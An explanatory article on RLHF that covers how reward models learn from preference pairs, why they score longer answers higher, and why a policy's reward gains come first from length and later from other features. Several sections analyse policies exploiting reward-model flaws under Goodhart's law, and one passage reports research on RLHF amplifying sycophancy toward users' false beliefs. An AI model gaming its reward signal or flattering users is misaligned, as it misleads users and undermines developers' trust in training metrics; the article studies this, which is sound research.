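# Reward scores and response length in RLHF: why early gains often come from longer answers and later gains from other changes

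## The observed pattern and the training procedure behind it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and further training shifts the language model towards high-scoring answers. Developers apply RLHF after a model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) calls it an important tool for deploying the latest machine-learning systems.

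In *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, Kutalev and Markoff (2024) describe how the average reward score rose during training of a 7-billion-parameter model at the Moscow company SaluteDevices. At first, the model's answers grew longer as the score rose. Later the score kept rising, which they attributed to unspecified "other changes in the LLM" (the large language model). A longer answer may be more complete or merely wordier, and the score alone does not distinguish the two. Interpreting the rise requires knowing how the score is produced and how training uses it.

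### From comparisons to a score

RLHF begins with a pre-trained language model that developers have already fine-tuned on example instructions and good responses to them. This earlier step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so papers often call the starting model the "SFT model". In the usual recipe, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) summarizes, the starting model writes two responses to each prompt and a human labeller picks the better one. Each comparison consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$.

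The comparisons train a reward model, which some papers, Kutalev and Markoff's among them, call a preference model. It is usually a language model with a new last layer. Where the old layer gave probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), the new one gives a single number, and the number at the final token of the response is the score $r(x,y)$. To connect scores with choices, most researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the statistics of paired comparisons:

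$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a labeller prefers the first response to the second. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

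$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

A pair that the reward model ranks correctly by two points adds about 0.13 to this loss, while a pair that it ranks wrongly by two points adds about 2.13. Training therefore focuses mostly on the pairs that the model still gets wrong. The loss has no term for why one response beat the other, so any feature that helps separate winners from losers will lower it, and length can be one.

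### What a score means

The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding 50 points to every response to just one prompt changes none of the predicted preferences. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by some function $f(x)$ of the prompt. They prove that equivalent reward functions imply the same preferences and the same best policy in the training that follows (the "policy" is the language model being trained).

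A score of 3 is thus neither good nor bad by itself. In an example from Kutalev and Markoff, an excellent response to one request scores 1 and a mediocre response to another scores 100. This can happen because most datasets lack comparisons across prompts, which would put the scores on a common scale. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory allows such comparisons. The training recipe in *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) instead shifts each prompt's scores by subtracting the score of a baseline response to the same prompt, so that the reward starts near zero and training is more stable.

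Kutalev and Markoff argue that even the gaps between scores are not comparable across prompts. A gap of 1,000 points on one request, they write, need not reflect a stronger human preference than a gap of one point on another. The Bradley-Terry formula, taken literally, implies the opposite, because a gap of a given size corresponds to the same odds on every prompt. Which view holds for a particular reward model depends on whether it is calibrated, meaning that labellers choose the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time when it leads by one point.

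Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic checked the calibration of their reward models in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The models were very well calibrated when trained only on helpfulness comparisons, and slightly under-confident when the data also covered harmlessness. Calibration was worse at high scores, and training moves the policy toward those scores. Kutalev and Markoff report how often their reward model ranked pairs correctly, which depends only on the sign of each score gap. Their caution is therefore reasonable for their own model, but too strong as a rule for all reward models.

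The policy's average score on a training curve needs to be compared with the starting model's average on the same prompts. Subtracting the starting model's average cancels each prompt's arbitrary offset, but it does not correct for differences in scale between prompts. If score gaps are ten times wider on some prompts than on others, those prompts can account for most of an apparent improvement.

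### Raising the score

The reinforcement learning stage most often uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm from 2017. In each round, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. Another network, the critic, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The advantage is the reward that actually followed minus the critic's prediction. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable, and it limits how far one update can move those probabilities. The policy therefore learns from the scores of its own varied responses, without being shown better ones.

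Left to itself this process can carry the policy a long way from the responses on which the reward model learned. Developers therefore subtract a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. With $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting model, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

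In practice, the reward for each response is its score minus a penalty, $\beta\,(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$. If the policy makes a response much more likely than it was under the reference model, that response needs a higher score to get the same reward. Rafailov and colleagues note that the penalty also keeps some variety in the output, where the policy might otherwise converge on a single high-scoring answer.

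The weight $\beta$ is the KL coefficient, and its effect is easiest to see in the exact solution of the objective:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If two responses are equally likely under the starting model and one scores 0.1 points higher, the ideal policy produces the higher-scoring one about twelve times as often as the other when $\beta = 0.04$, but only 2.3 times as often when $\beta = 0.12$. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a study of length in RLHF, uses these values as its ordinary and high settings. Because a smaller $\beta$ favours high-scoring responses more strongly, $1/\beta$ serves as a measure of optimisation pressure. In the formula, adding a constant to all the scores changes nothing, but doubling them has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a KL coefficient is hard to interpret without knowing the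 scale of the reward model's scores.

Training usually stops well short of the exact solution, and in some runs the penalty is very small. Bai and colleagues set its coefficient to 0.001. Since the KL divergence in their runs typically stayed below 100, the penalty lowered the reward by less than 0.1, and they thought it might be unnecessary. In a run like that, how far the policy moves depends more on the length of training than on the coefficient.

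RLHF optimises a learned approximation of human judgement, so it is vulnerable to Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

### The run with the 7-billion-parameter model

Kutalev and Markoff divided their work into ten types of task: brainstorming, chat, closed and open question answering, text generation, summarisation, rewriting, translation, classification and extraction. They did this because early experiments with a general set of comparisons had produced models that improved very unevenly across types. Each type had its own criteria, ranked by importance. In chat, the better response was the more empathetic and interesting one, and it did not have to be truthful, complete or concise. In open question answering, truthfulness came first and completeness second. They balanced the requests for PPO training across the ten types.

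The two researchers acknowledge that their comparison data, about 200,000 examples, had a weakness because other models wrote the responses. The starting model usually writes them, because a reward model is reliable only on the kind of text it was trained on, and during PPO it has to score the policy's own text. In an early attempt, the researchers trained a reward model on responses from ChatGPT 3.5, GPT-4 and various versions of Llama and Mistral, then tested it on pairs that their own model had written. It agreed with human assessors 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Longer responses also won most of the comparisons in every task type, so a reward model trained on the data could learn to favour length.

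PPO needs four models at once: the policy, the starting model, the critic and the reward model. To fit them into memory, Kutalev and Markoff loaded the starting model once and represented the other three as small sets of additional weights on top of it. Their reward model was therefore no larger than the policy, although they argue that it should preferably be larger because it has to distinguish the policy's best outputs from its worst.

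Training was unstable at first, and the average and range of the scores fluctuated. Rescaling the scores with a moving average, as earlier work had done, did not stop runs from suddenly diverging. Rescaling the advantages within each batch worked much better. It keeps the size of the updates roughly constant throughout training, even late in a run, when the score has little left to gain. The direction of the updates then becomes chaotic, and the model slowly deteriorates. Some late changes in a policy may therefore not improve the score. The researchers stopped training early to avoid this stage, using standard benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding to detect signs of deterioration.

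The plots show the policy's average score with and without the KL penalty, with the starting model's average on the same requests as a baseline. The policy's score grew steadily and ended well above the baseline. Average response length rose with the score during the initial stage, but the two curves then diverged.

The claim that later gains came from "other changes" is a natural inference from the divergence between the reward and length curves, but average length is a coarse summary. Responses could grow longer on tasks where length raises the score most and shorter on others, leaving the average flat while length still contributed to the score. This is quite possible in a run covering ten task types with different standards. The divergence shows that the score could rise without an increase in average length, but it doesn't show that length had stopped mattering.

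Kutalev and Markoff compared the finished model side by side with the starting model and found that the finished model was better on some types of task and worse on others, despite its higher reward score. They suggest that, on the tasks that got worse, the reward model was less effective at judging the kind of response the starting model produces.

Their experiments with direct preference optimisation (DPO) provide some support for this. Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. When trained on the original 200,000 comparisons, the DPO model beat the starting model by 57 to 43 but got worse on some tasks. When trained on about 11,000 comparisons between the starting model's own responses, it won by 64 to 36 and got worse on none of the ten task types. The source of the responses may not explain the whole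 difference, because the number of passes through the data also differed and the second set contained only examples on which all the assessors agreed. The researchers also did not repeat the PPO run with a reward model trained on such data.

This is a single run from 2024 on a model that is small by present standards, so it is limited evidence for a general pattern. Nobody separated the part of its score gain due to length from the part due to everything else. Singhal and colleagues had already done this on other data by comparing responses of similar length from before and after PPO. The run also has no human ratings from during training. The side-by-side comparison covers only the finished model, so it doesn't show whether the early stage of lengthening or the later stage helped, or whether one partly reversed the effect of the other. Bai and colleagues collected such ratings by having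 crowdworkers compare snapshots of a policy from several points in training. The crowdworkers judged that the policy improved significantly, but their ratings did not match what the reward model's scores had predicted.

When the reward score rises, the person running the training has to ask how much of the gain comes from longer answers, what accounts for the rest, whether people would agree that the answers have improved, and what can be done where the score has risen for the wrong reasons.

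## Why reward models score longer responses higher

A reward model learns from pairs of responses, so one possible source of length bias is that the longer response in a pair is preferred more often. Singhal and colleagues measured how often this happens in three public datasets. In WebGPT, where human labellers compared answers to open-ended questions, the longer answer was preferred 55.7% of the time. In Stack, which consists of technical questions from Stack Exchange and treats the answer with more upvotes as the preferred one, the figure was 59.6%. RLCD involves no human judgement. A language model writes both responses, with prompts that steer one of them towards being unhelpful, and the other counts as preferred. The longer response was preferred in 63.1% of these pairs.

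The comparisons that Kutalev and Markoff used favoured longer responses more strongly. The longer response won 56% of the pairs in extraction tasks, 78% in summarisation, and between 65% and 77% in the other eight task types.

Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on each of their three datasets, then measured the correlation between length and score within sets of eight responses to the same prompt. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means they have no straight-line relation. The averages were 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. Squaring these figures shows roughly how much of the variation in score is associated with length, which is about half for WebGPT, 30% for Stack and 45% for RLCD. A correlation coefficient misses any curve in the relation. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) drops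 the straight-line assumption of earlier work and uses a small additional model to learn the shape.

WebGPT has the mildest imbalance of the three datasets and the strongest correlation, so the imbalance can't be the whole explanation.

### How a mild imbalance becomes a strong bias

Suppose that a reward model could learn nothing from WebGPT except which response is longer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the loss is lowest when the longer response leads by

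$$\log\frac{0.557}{0.443} \approx 0.23 \text{ points.}$$

This small bonus correctly reproduces the 55.7% in the data. But the score would depend only on length, so its correlation with length would be close to 1. Even a small length bonus can therefore produce a high correlation if the reward model has learned little else that makes scores differ.

The accuracy figures fit this account. The WebGPT reward model ranked 61.5% of test pairs correctly, about six percentage points better than always picking the longer response. The margin was about 10 points on Stack and 17 on RLCD. A small reward bonus for length can also have a large effect during reinforcement learning. When developers rescale the advantages in each batch, as Kutalev and Markoff did, reward differences of a fraction of a point produce updates of the usual size.

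Singhal and colleagues tracked every training pair over several passes through the data to see what their reward models were learning. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the preferred response's score and averaged the difference over all passes except the first, which was noisy. A large positive average means the reward model confidently ranks the pair correctly, and a large negative average means it is confidently wrong. Most averages were near zero and hardly changed during training, so the models had learned little from most of the pairs.

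The researchers then grouped the pairs by this average and calculated how often the longer response was labelled as preferred in each group. This share rose steadily with the average. The preferred response was usually the longer one in pairs that the reward model ranked confidently and correctly. In pairs that it ranked confidently but incorrectly, the preferred response was overwhelmingly the shorter one, and the model had scored the longer one higher. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT.

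Singhal and colleagues conclude that a small set of "easy" pairs, in which length correctly predicts the preferred response, may have a disproportionate influence on training. One plausible reason is that a reward model can use length in the same way in every pair, whatever the subject. Scoring longer responses higher lowers the loss on somewhat more than half of the pairs, while learning to recognise a mistake about tax law helps only with the few pairs that contain one.

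The easy pairs probably don't fully explain the correlation between length and reward, though. When the researchers retrained the reward model on roughly half of each dataset, keeping examples on which the first model had low confidence, the correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD. Accuracy fell on all three.

### What remains after balancing the data

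If reward models favor longer responses because those responses win more often in the preference data, balancing the data should reduce the bias. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until, for each size of length difference, the longer and the shorter response won equally often. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length disappeared (−0.13), but accuracy dropped to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On Stack, the correlation also disappeared and accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, still well above chance, so the data did contain something other than length to learn. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62, even though length no longer predicted the preferred response.

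Kutalev and Markoff balanced their data more simply, using equal numbers of pairs won by the longer response and by the shorter one. They tested the resulting reward model on held-out pairs from the same dataset, then on pairs written by their own starting model and judged by human assessors. The last three columns below give its accuracy.

| Task type | Pairs won by the longer response, before balancing | Dataset pairs, shorter is better | Starting model's pairs, longer is better | Starting model's pairs, shorter is better |
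|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 74.1% | 57.7% | 58.8% | 45.2% |
| Chat | 76.6% | 69.1% | 64.9% | 44.4% |
| Closed question answering | 67.9% | 82.4% | 61.3% | 56.7% |
| Generation | 65.3% | 78.0% | 65.3% | 61.8% |
| Open question answering | 73.2% | 68.8% | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| Summarisation | 78.0% | 59.4% | 71.7% | 33.7% |
| Rewriting | 71.5% | 48.4% | 71.4% | 45.5% |
| Translation | 69.9% | 78.1% | 72.2% | 36.5% |
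| Classification | 65.7% | 56.3% | 67.8% | 45.6% |
| Extraction | 55.6% | 74.4% | 74.6% | 36.4% |

When the shorter response was better, the reward model still beat chance in nine of the ten task types on the dataset's own pairs, but in only two, closed question answering and generation, on the starting model's pairs. In summarisation, it scored the longer response higher in 72% of the pairs where the assessors also preferred it and 66% of those where they did not, so its ranking of two summaries depended far more on their length than on their quality.

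The two researchers take this as evidence that their reward model failed to learn criteria other than length. The third column, however, suggests that it had learned other criteria, but that these worked mainly on text like its training data, while its preference for length carried over to new text. The method also equalised only the number of pairs, not the size of the length differences. If winning responses were 300 words longer in one half of the pairs and 20 words shorter in the other, the data would still have favoured length.

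### Whether length is part of quality

Calling this tendency a bias assumes that it is a mistake, which is disputable. A longer answer can cover more of the question, and people often want that. Completeness was among Kutalev and Markoff's criteria for eight of their ten task types. Singhal and colleagues also accept that optimising for length may be legitimate where length reflects how informative a response is. On this view, the labellers had good reasons to prefer longer answers, and the reward model learned what they wanted.

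*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) offers experimental support. The paper divides response quality into "desirability", which covers things like correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and "information mass", which usually grows with length. It measures information mass by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the instruction. In the experiments, GPT-4 wrote and judged responses to instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark.

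Three copies of the same GPT-4 answer contained no more information than one copy, and they lost to the single copy more often than they won. Answers filled with broad, unrelated detail also lost to the originals and had about the same information mass. When the researchers instead asked for more or less detail without changing desirability, detailed answers beat the originals and concise answers lost to them. In these tests, extra length helped only when it added information.

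This is good evidence that GPT-4 doesn't simply count words, but weaker evidence that its preference is sound. GPT-4 is a general model acting as a judge, and a reward model trained on a few thousand comparisons may behave more crudely. Entropy also doesn't distinguish useful information from information nobody asked for. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, where the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose a long discussion of context and nuance, while the human choice was the concise answer.

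The opposing view is that the reward model uses length as a shortcut for quality because the two are correlated in the training data. Some of Kutalev and Markoff's figures are hard to explain otherwise. Chat responses did not have to be complete, yet the longer one won 77% of chat pairs. Longer responses won most often in summarization, even though conciseness was a criterion there. However, longer chat responses may have been more empathetic. The stronger models may also have tended to write longer responses, in which case length would partly have indicated which model wrote the response.

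The right length for an answer depends on the request, so raw length is a poor measure of quality. Under the annotation guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human comparisons, annotators rate verbosity against what the prompt calls for. A bare "yes" to a yes-or-no question is succinct, and two responses of the same length can get opposite ratings if they answer different prompts.

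Longer answers are often better, but it matters whether the score still rises when the extra words add nothing. This is important even if the labellers were right to prefer longer answers, because a policy in training can usually add words more easily than it can add correct and relevant facts. Goodhart's law therefore applies even if length predicted quality well among the original responses.

### Changing the length and keeping the content

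A correlation between reward and length does not establish that a reward model favors length itself. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with sentiment. If the negative responses in a dataset also contain more typos, comparing the average scores of positive and negative responses will also measure the effect of typos, and could show a large effect of sentiment even if the reward model is insensitive to it. Similarly, if the longer responses in a set are also more accurate, the scores of a reward model that responds only to accuracy will correlate with length.

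To isolate the effect of one feature, one can ask a language model to change only that feature in each response, but rewriting has side effects. GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever else it is told to do, so the score difference between the original and the rewrite includes the effect of those corrections. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite each response twice. To measure the effect of length, one would lengthen a short response, shorten the result, and compare the scores of the two rewrites. Both have been through the rewriter, so its side effects cancel on average.

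The rewriting method provably works if its side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and contribute to the score independently of the feature under study. The first condition looks doubtful for length, because lengthening a text requires new material, while shortening it requires selecting what to remove.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. The reward models tested favoured the more verbose version in 60.1% of cases. The researchers also collected three human judgements on each pair and found that the reward models disagreed substantially with the human majority on length. They did the same for list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Averaged over all five features, the correlation with human choices was −0.12, while the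 correlation with a reward model's choices was +0.36. These averages don't isolate the effect of length, but they show that reward models favoured features that people, on balance, mildly disliked.

The sample rewrite also shows how hard it is to change length while keeping content fixed. The short version states that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The verbose version also mentions jogging and cycling, a duration of 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol. Most of this is padding, but some readers would count the duration as useful information.

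Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, ran a much larger test on a small reward model with 3 billion parameters. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite responses from 49,861 pairs to change their length but keep their meaning. In 47.4% of the pairs, the change of length reversed the reward model's ranking. The researchers had selected pairs in which the preferred response was clearly the longer one, so this figure isn't an estimate for preference data in general. They also tested another reward model of the same size on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred a considerably shorter response. It scored the preferred response higher in only 24.9% of these pairs.

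### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

Many of these results come from small or old reward models. Developers have since built training sets meant to remove the preference for verbosity, and some newer reward models wrongly favor shorter responses instead.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence in *One Bias After Another*. They used grade-school mathematics problems because a correct solution can be short or long. For each problem, they took a concise correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect solution of similar length (184 words) and a verbose rewrite of the correct one (477 words). They measured how often five reward models scored each version of the correct solution above the incorrect one. A reward model without length bias should do equally well with the concise and verbose versions.

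| Reward model | Accuracy with the concise correct solution | Accuracy with the verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, has the classic bias toward longer responses. It could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, and its apparent success with verbose solutions came from their length. The four newer models did worse when the correct solution was verbose, by 7.5 to 25 percentage points. They include Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. Fein and colleagues call this overcorrection, since these models sometimes score a concise wrong answer above a verbose right one.

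Some of the drop may be reasonable. Few people want a 477-word answer to a grade-school problem, and the 8-billion-parameter model that wrote the padded versions may have introduced errors. But a wrong answer should not score higher than a right one just because it is shorter. The test covers only mathematics, and the researchers note that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure in open-ended writing.

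Correlations have also fallen. Fein and colleagues generated 64 responses to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts and found that, within a prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.10 in absolute value across the five models. This is far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found, although the two studies used different prompts and responses.

Correlations between length and reward score tend to be higher across all prompts than within individual prompts, and they are easy to misread. Skywork-Llama-8B had an overall correlation of 0.27 on RewardBench 2, although it gave verbose mathematics solutions lower scores. One likely reason is that some prompts call for longer answers, and those answers also happen to score higher. The same caution applies to the overall correlation of 0.31 across 5,000 prompts in *PIKA* (2025), a synthetic training dataset with five candidate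 responses to each prompt. The highest-scoring candidate was the longest in 30.8% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance, so length had some influence on the selection but did not dominate it.

The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested were trained on an earlier version of the Skywork data, and they still tended to score verbose answers higher on everyday questions. The newer Skywork models tend to score shorter answers higher on mathematics. Because both the training data and the task differ, it is unclear which explains the reversal. Developers can't infer the direction of the bias from a reward model's age or leaderboard rank, but they can measure it before training by scoring short and long versions of the same correct answers to the prompts the run will use.

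## Why length rises first and other features later

Training against a reward model that favours longer responses makes a policy's answers longer. It is less obvious why length would rise early and then level off while the score keeps growing. The exact solution of the training objective, given earlier, explains part of it. Written with the optimisation pressure $t = 1/\beta$, it is

$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,t\,r(x,y)}.$$

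The ideal policy only reweights responses that the starting model could already produce.

The formula gives the policy at the end of training for a given KL coefficient, but in an idealised model of training, $t$ also measures progress through the run. Suppose each update multiplies the probability of every response by $e^{\eta r}$, where $\eta$ is a small number, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. After $n$ updates, the policy is the one in the formula with $t = n\eta$. Real PPO updates follow this path only roughly, because the policy learns from a limited number of samples and uses the same weights for every prompt.

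### How the average of a feature changes

Let $g(x,y)$ be any numerical feature of a response, such as its length in tokens, or 1 if it contains a list and 0 if it doesn't. For any bounded feature and a fixed prompt, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_t[g] - \mathbb{E}_0[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_0\big(g,\, e^{tr}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_0\big[e^{tr}\big]},$$

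where the subscript 0 refers to the starting model's responses and $t$ to those of the ideal policy. The proof is short. The new average is $\mathbb{E}_0[g\,e^{tr}]/\mathbb{E}_0[e^{tr}]$, and subtracting $\mathbb{E}_0[g]$ leaves a covariance on top. At low pressure $e^{tr}$ is close to $1 + tr$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_t[g] - \mathbb{E}_0[g] \approx t\,\mathrm{Cov}_0(g, r).$$

The average of any feature therefore changes by $t$ times its covariance with the reward. This is true even if the reward model responds only to something correlated with the feature, as accuracy may be with length.

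Shapira and colleagues used the result to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's false beliefs. For each question in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they sampled 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then used best-of-N selection, which samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement scored higher on average and decreased on the others. The covariance predicted the direction of the change, but best-of-N doesn't train the model, so the experiment can't test the order of changes during a training run.

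For length, the covariance is the correlation $\rho$ between length and reward multiplied by their two standard deviations:

$$\text{change in mean length} \approx t\,\rho\,\sigma_{\text{length}}\,\sigma_r.$$

Since $t$ and $\sigma_r$ are the same for every feature, a feature's correlation with reward determines how far it moves, measured in its own standard deviations. Singhal and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.72 between length and reward on WebGPT. The squared correlations of mutually uncorrelated features with reward cannot add up to more than 1, so no feature uncorrelated with length could have a correlation with reward above 0.69, and any such feature would move less than length.

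Length also varies a lot between samples. When Singhal and colleagues drew eight responses from the starting model and kept the longest, average length rose from 100 to 141 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 249 on Stack and from 59 to 117 on RLCD. In a normal distribution, the longest of eight averages about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, so these figures suggest standard deviations of very roughly 30 to 40 tokens. Training can therefore lengthen answers from the first update by favouring the longer samples.

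### Why this alone does not produce two stages

The low-pressure formula also applies partway through training, with the current policy as the new starting point. A small increase in pressure changes the average of $g$ at the rate $\mathrm{Cov}_t(g,r)$ and raises the average score at the rate $\mathrm{Var}_t(r)$, the variance of the score among the current policy's responses. Length can matter less later only if these quantities change as the policy does.

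In the simplest case they don't. Suppose that the features of the starting model's responses follow a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and that the reward is a weighted sum of them with weights $w$. Multiplying a normal distribution by $e^{tr}$ then shifts its mean by $t\,\Sigma w$ and leaves $\Sigma$ unchanged. Feature $i$ adds $t\,w_i(\Sigma w)_i$ to the score, and its share of the gain is

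$$\frac{w_i\,(\Sigma w)_i}{w^{\top}\Sigma\, w}.$$

The pressure $t$ cancels out, so if length accounts for 60% of the early gain, it also accounts for 60% of the late gain. Both the score and the average length rise in straight lines for as long as training continues. A strong correlation between length and reward therefore explains why length rises early, but not why it stops rising. For the gains to come in two stages, either further lengthening must stop raising the score or some other feature must start changing late.

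### How length can run out

Most training setups cap the number of tokens in a response. As more responses reach the cap, their lengths vary less, the covariance between length and reward shrinks, and the average length stops rising. This may have happened on Stack, where the starting model already wrote responses close to the limit and PPO lengthened them only from 203 to 257 tokens on average, compared with 100 to 230 on WebGPT. Singhal and colleagues found that 53% of the score gain on Stack remained when they compared responses of similar length, against 2% on WebGPT and 27% on RLCD.

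They suggest the limit as the likely reason, but add that technical questions may depend more on features other than length. Of the three reward models, the Stack model also had the weakest correlation with length. This comparison is between datasets, so it doesn't directly show what changes during a run.

Gains from length can also end without a length cap, if the reward stops rising as answers get longer. A reward model might score a 200-token answer well above a 100-token one but a 400-token answer no higher than a 300-token one. Once most responses are long enough that extra length no longer raises the reward, the covariance between length and reward is near zero.

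A falling learning rate slows all changes to the policy, so it would flatten the score along with the length. It can't explain a score that keeps rising after length levels off.

### How another feature can start late

Some features, such as a worked example or a compliment to the user, are either present or absent. If such a feature occurs in a fraction $p$ of responses, and responses with it score $\delta$ points higher on average, its covariance with reward is $p(1-p)\,\delta$. At the same $\delta$, a feature present in half of the responses initially spreads about 25 times as fast as one present in 1% of them. As the rare feature becomes more common, $p(1-p)$ increases and the feature spreads faster, then slows once most responses have it.

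In an example with invented numbers, response length has a standard deviation of 50 tokens, and each token adds 0.01 points to the reward. A second feature, independent of length, occurs in 1% of the starting model's responses and adds 2 points. By the formula for normal distributions, each unit of $t$ adds $50^2 \times 0.01 = 25$ tokens to the average length, which raises the average reward by 0.25 points. Each unit of $t$ also multiplies the odds that a response has the second feature by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

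| Increase in pressure | Gain from length | Gain from the rare feature | Length's share of the new gain | Responses with the rare feature afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t$ from 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 68% | 7% |
| $t$ from 1 to 2 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 30% | 36% |
| $t$ from 2 to 3 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 22% | 80% |
| $t$ from 3 to 4 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 43% | 97% |

At first most of the gain comes from length, even though one occurrence of the rare feature raises the reward as much as 200 extra tokens do. Length's share of the gain falls to 22% and then recovers once nearly every response has the feature. A period when other features account for most of the gain can therefore be temporary.

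However, the example reproduces only half of the pattern, because average length keeps rising by 25 tokens per step instead of leveling off. A feature that starts rising later changes what contributes to the reward gain, but it doesn't stop responses from getting longer.

Now suppose that the reward for length flattens, so that a response $\ell$ tokens longer than the starting average earns $0.01\,\ell - 0.0001\,\ell^2$ points. The reward rises at the same rate as before around the starting average but peaks 50 tokens above it. The average length then grows by 17 tokens in the first step, 8 in the second and 5 in the third, and length's share of each step's gain falls from 65% to 14% to 5%. Length levels off while the score continues to rise, as in the run that Kutalev and Markoff described.

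Even without the rare feature, the score could keep rising after length levelled off, as long as more ordinary features kept improving steadily. The two-stage pattern therefore depends on length levelling off, and a rare feature only makes the later stage more pronounced.

The one exception is when the late feature occurs mainly in short responses. In the version with a constant reward per token, suppose that responses with the rare feature are on average 60 tokens shorter but still score 2 points higher overall. As the feature spreads from 36% to 80% of responses, it removes about 27 tokens from the average, slightly more than the 25 that the reward for length adds. The average length stays almost flat, although each extra token still adds as much reward as before. On a training curve, this would look the same as if extra length had stopped increasing the reward.

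Shapira and colleagues point out another way a feature can start late. At high pressure, a few responses with very high scores can outweigh all the others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a joke lowers the score by 0.5 points in 95% of the responses that contain one and raises it by 3 points in the remaining 5%. Jokes lower the score on average, and at $t = 0.5$ the ideal policy produces fewer of them than the starting model. By $t = 1$ it produces more, because the few successful jokes outweigh the rest. Someone who measured only average scores before training would have expected jokes to disappear.

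The order of events in these examples is more informative than the value of $t$ at which each one happens, because the effect of $t$ depends on the scale of the rewards.

### Evidence from runs at different pressures

If other features start late, they should account for a larger share of the gain at higher pressure. Singhal and colleagues trained policies with KL coefficients of 0.12 and 0.04, which allows a rough check because a lower coefficient means higher pressure. From 0.12 to 0.04, the share of the gain that remained at similar lengths rose from 19% to 27% on RLCD, barely changed on Stack (57% to 53%), and fell from 15% to 2% on WebGPT.

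Only the RLCD result goes in the expected direction. On WebGPT, the higher pressure raised the total gain from 0.20 to 0.82 points, but the part not due to length stayed at 0.02 or 0.03, so nearly all of the increase came from length. The 2% figure is uncertain because few responses in that run were as short as the starting model's, which left little to compare. Still, these runs give no general support for a second stage, and on WebGPT it may never have begun.

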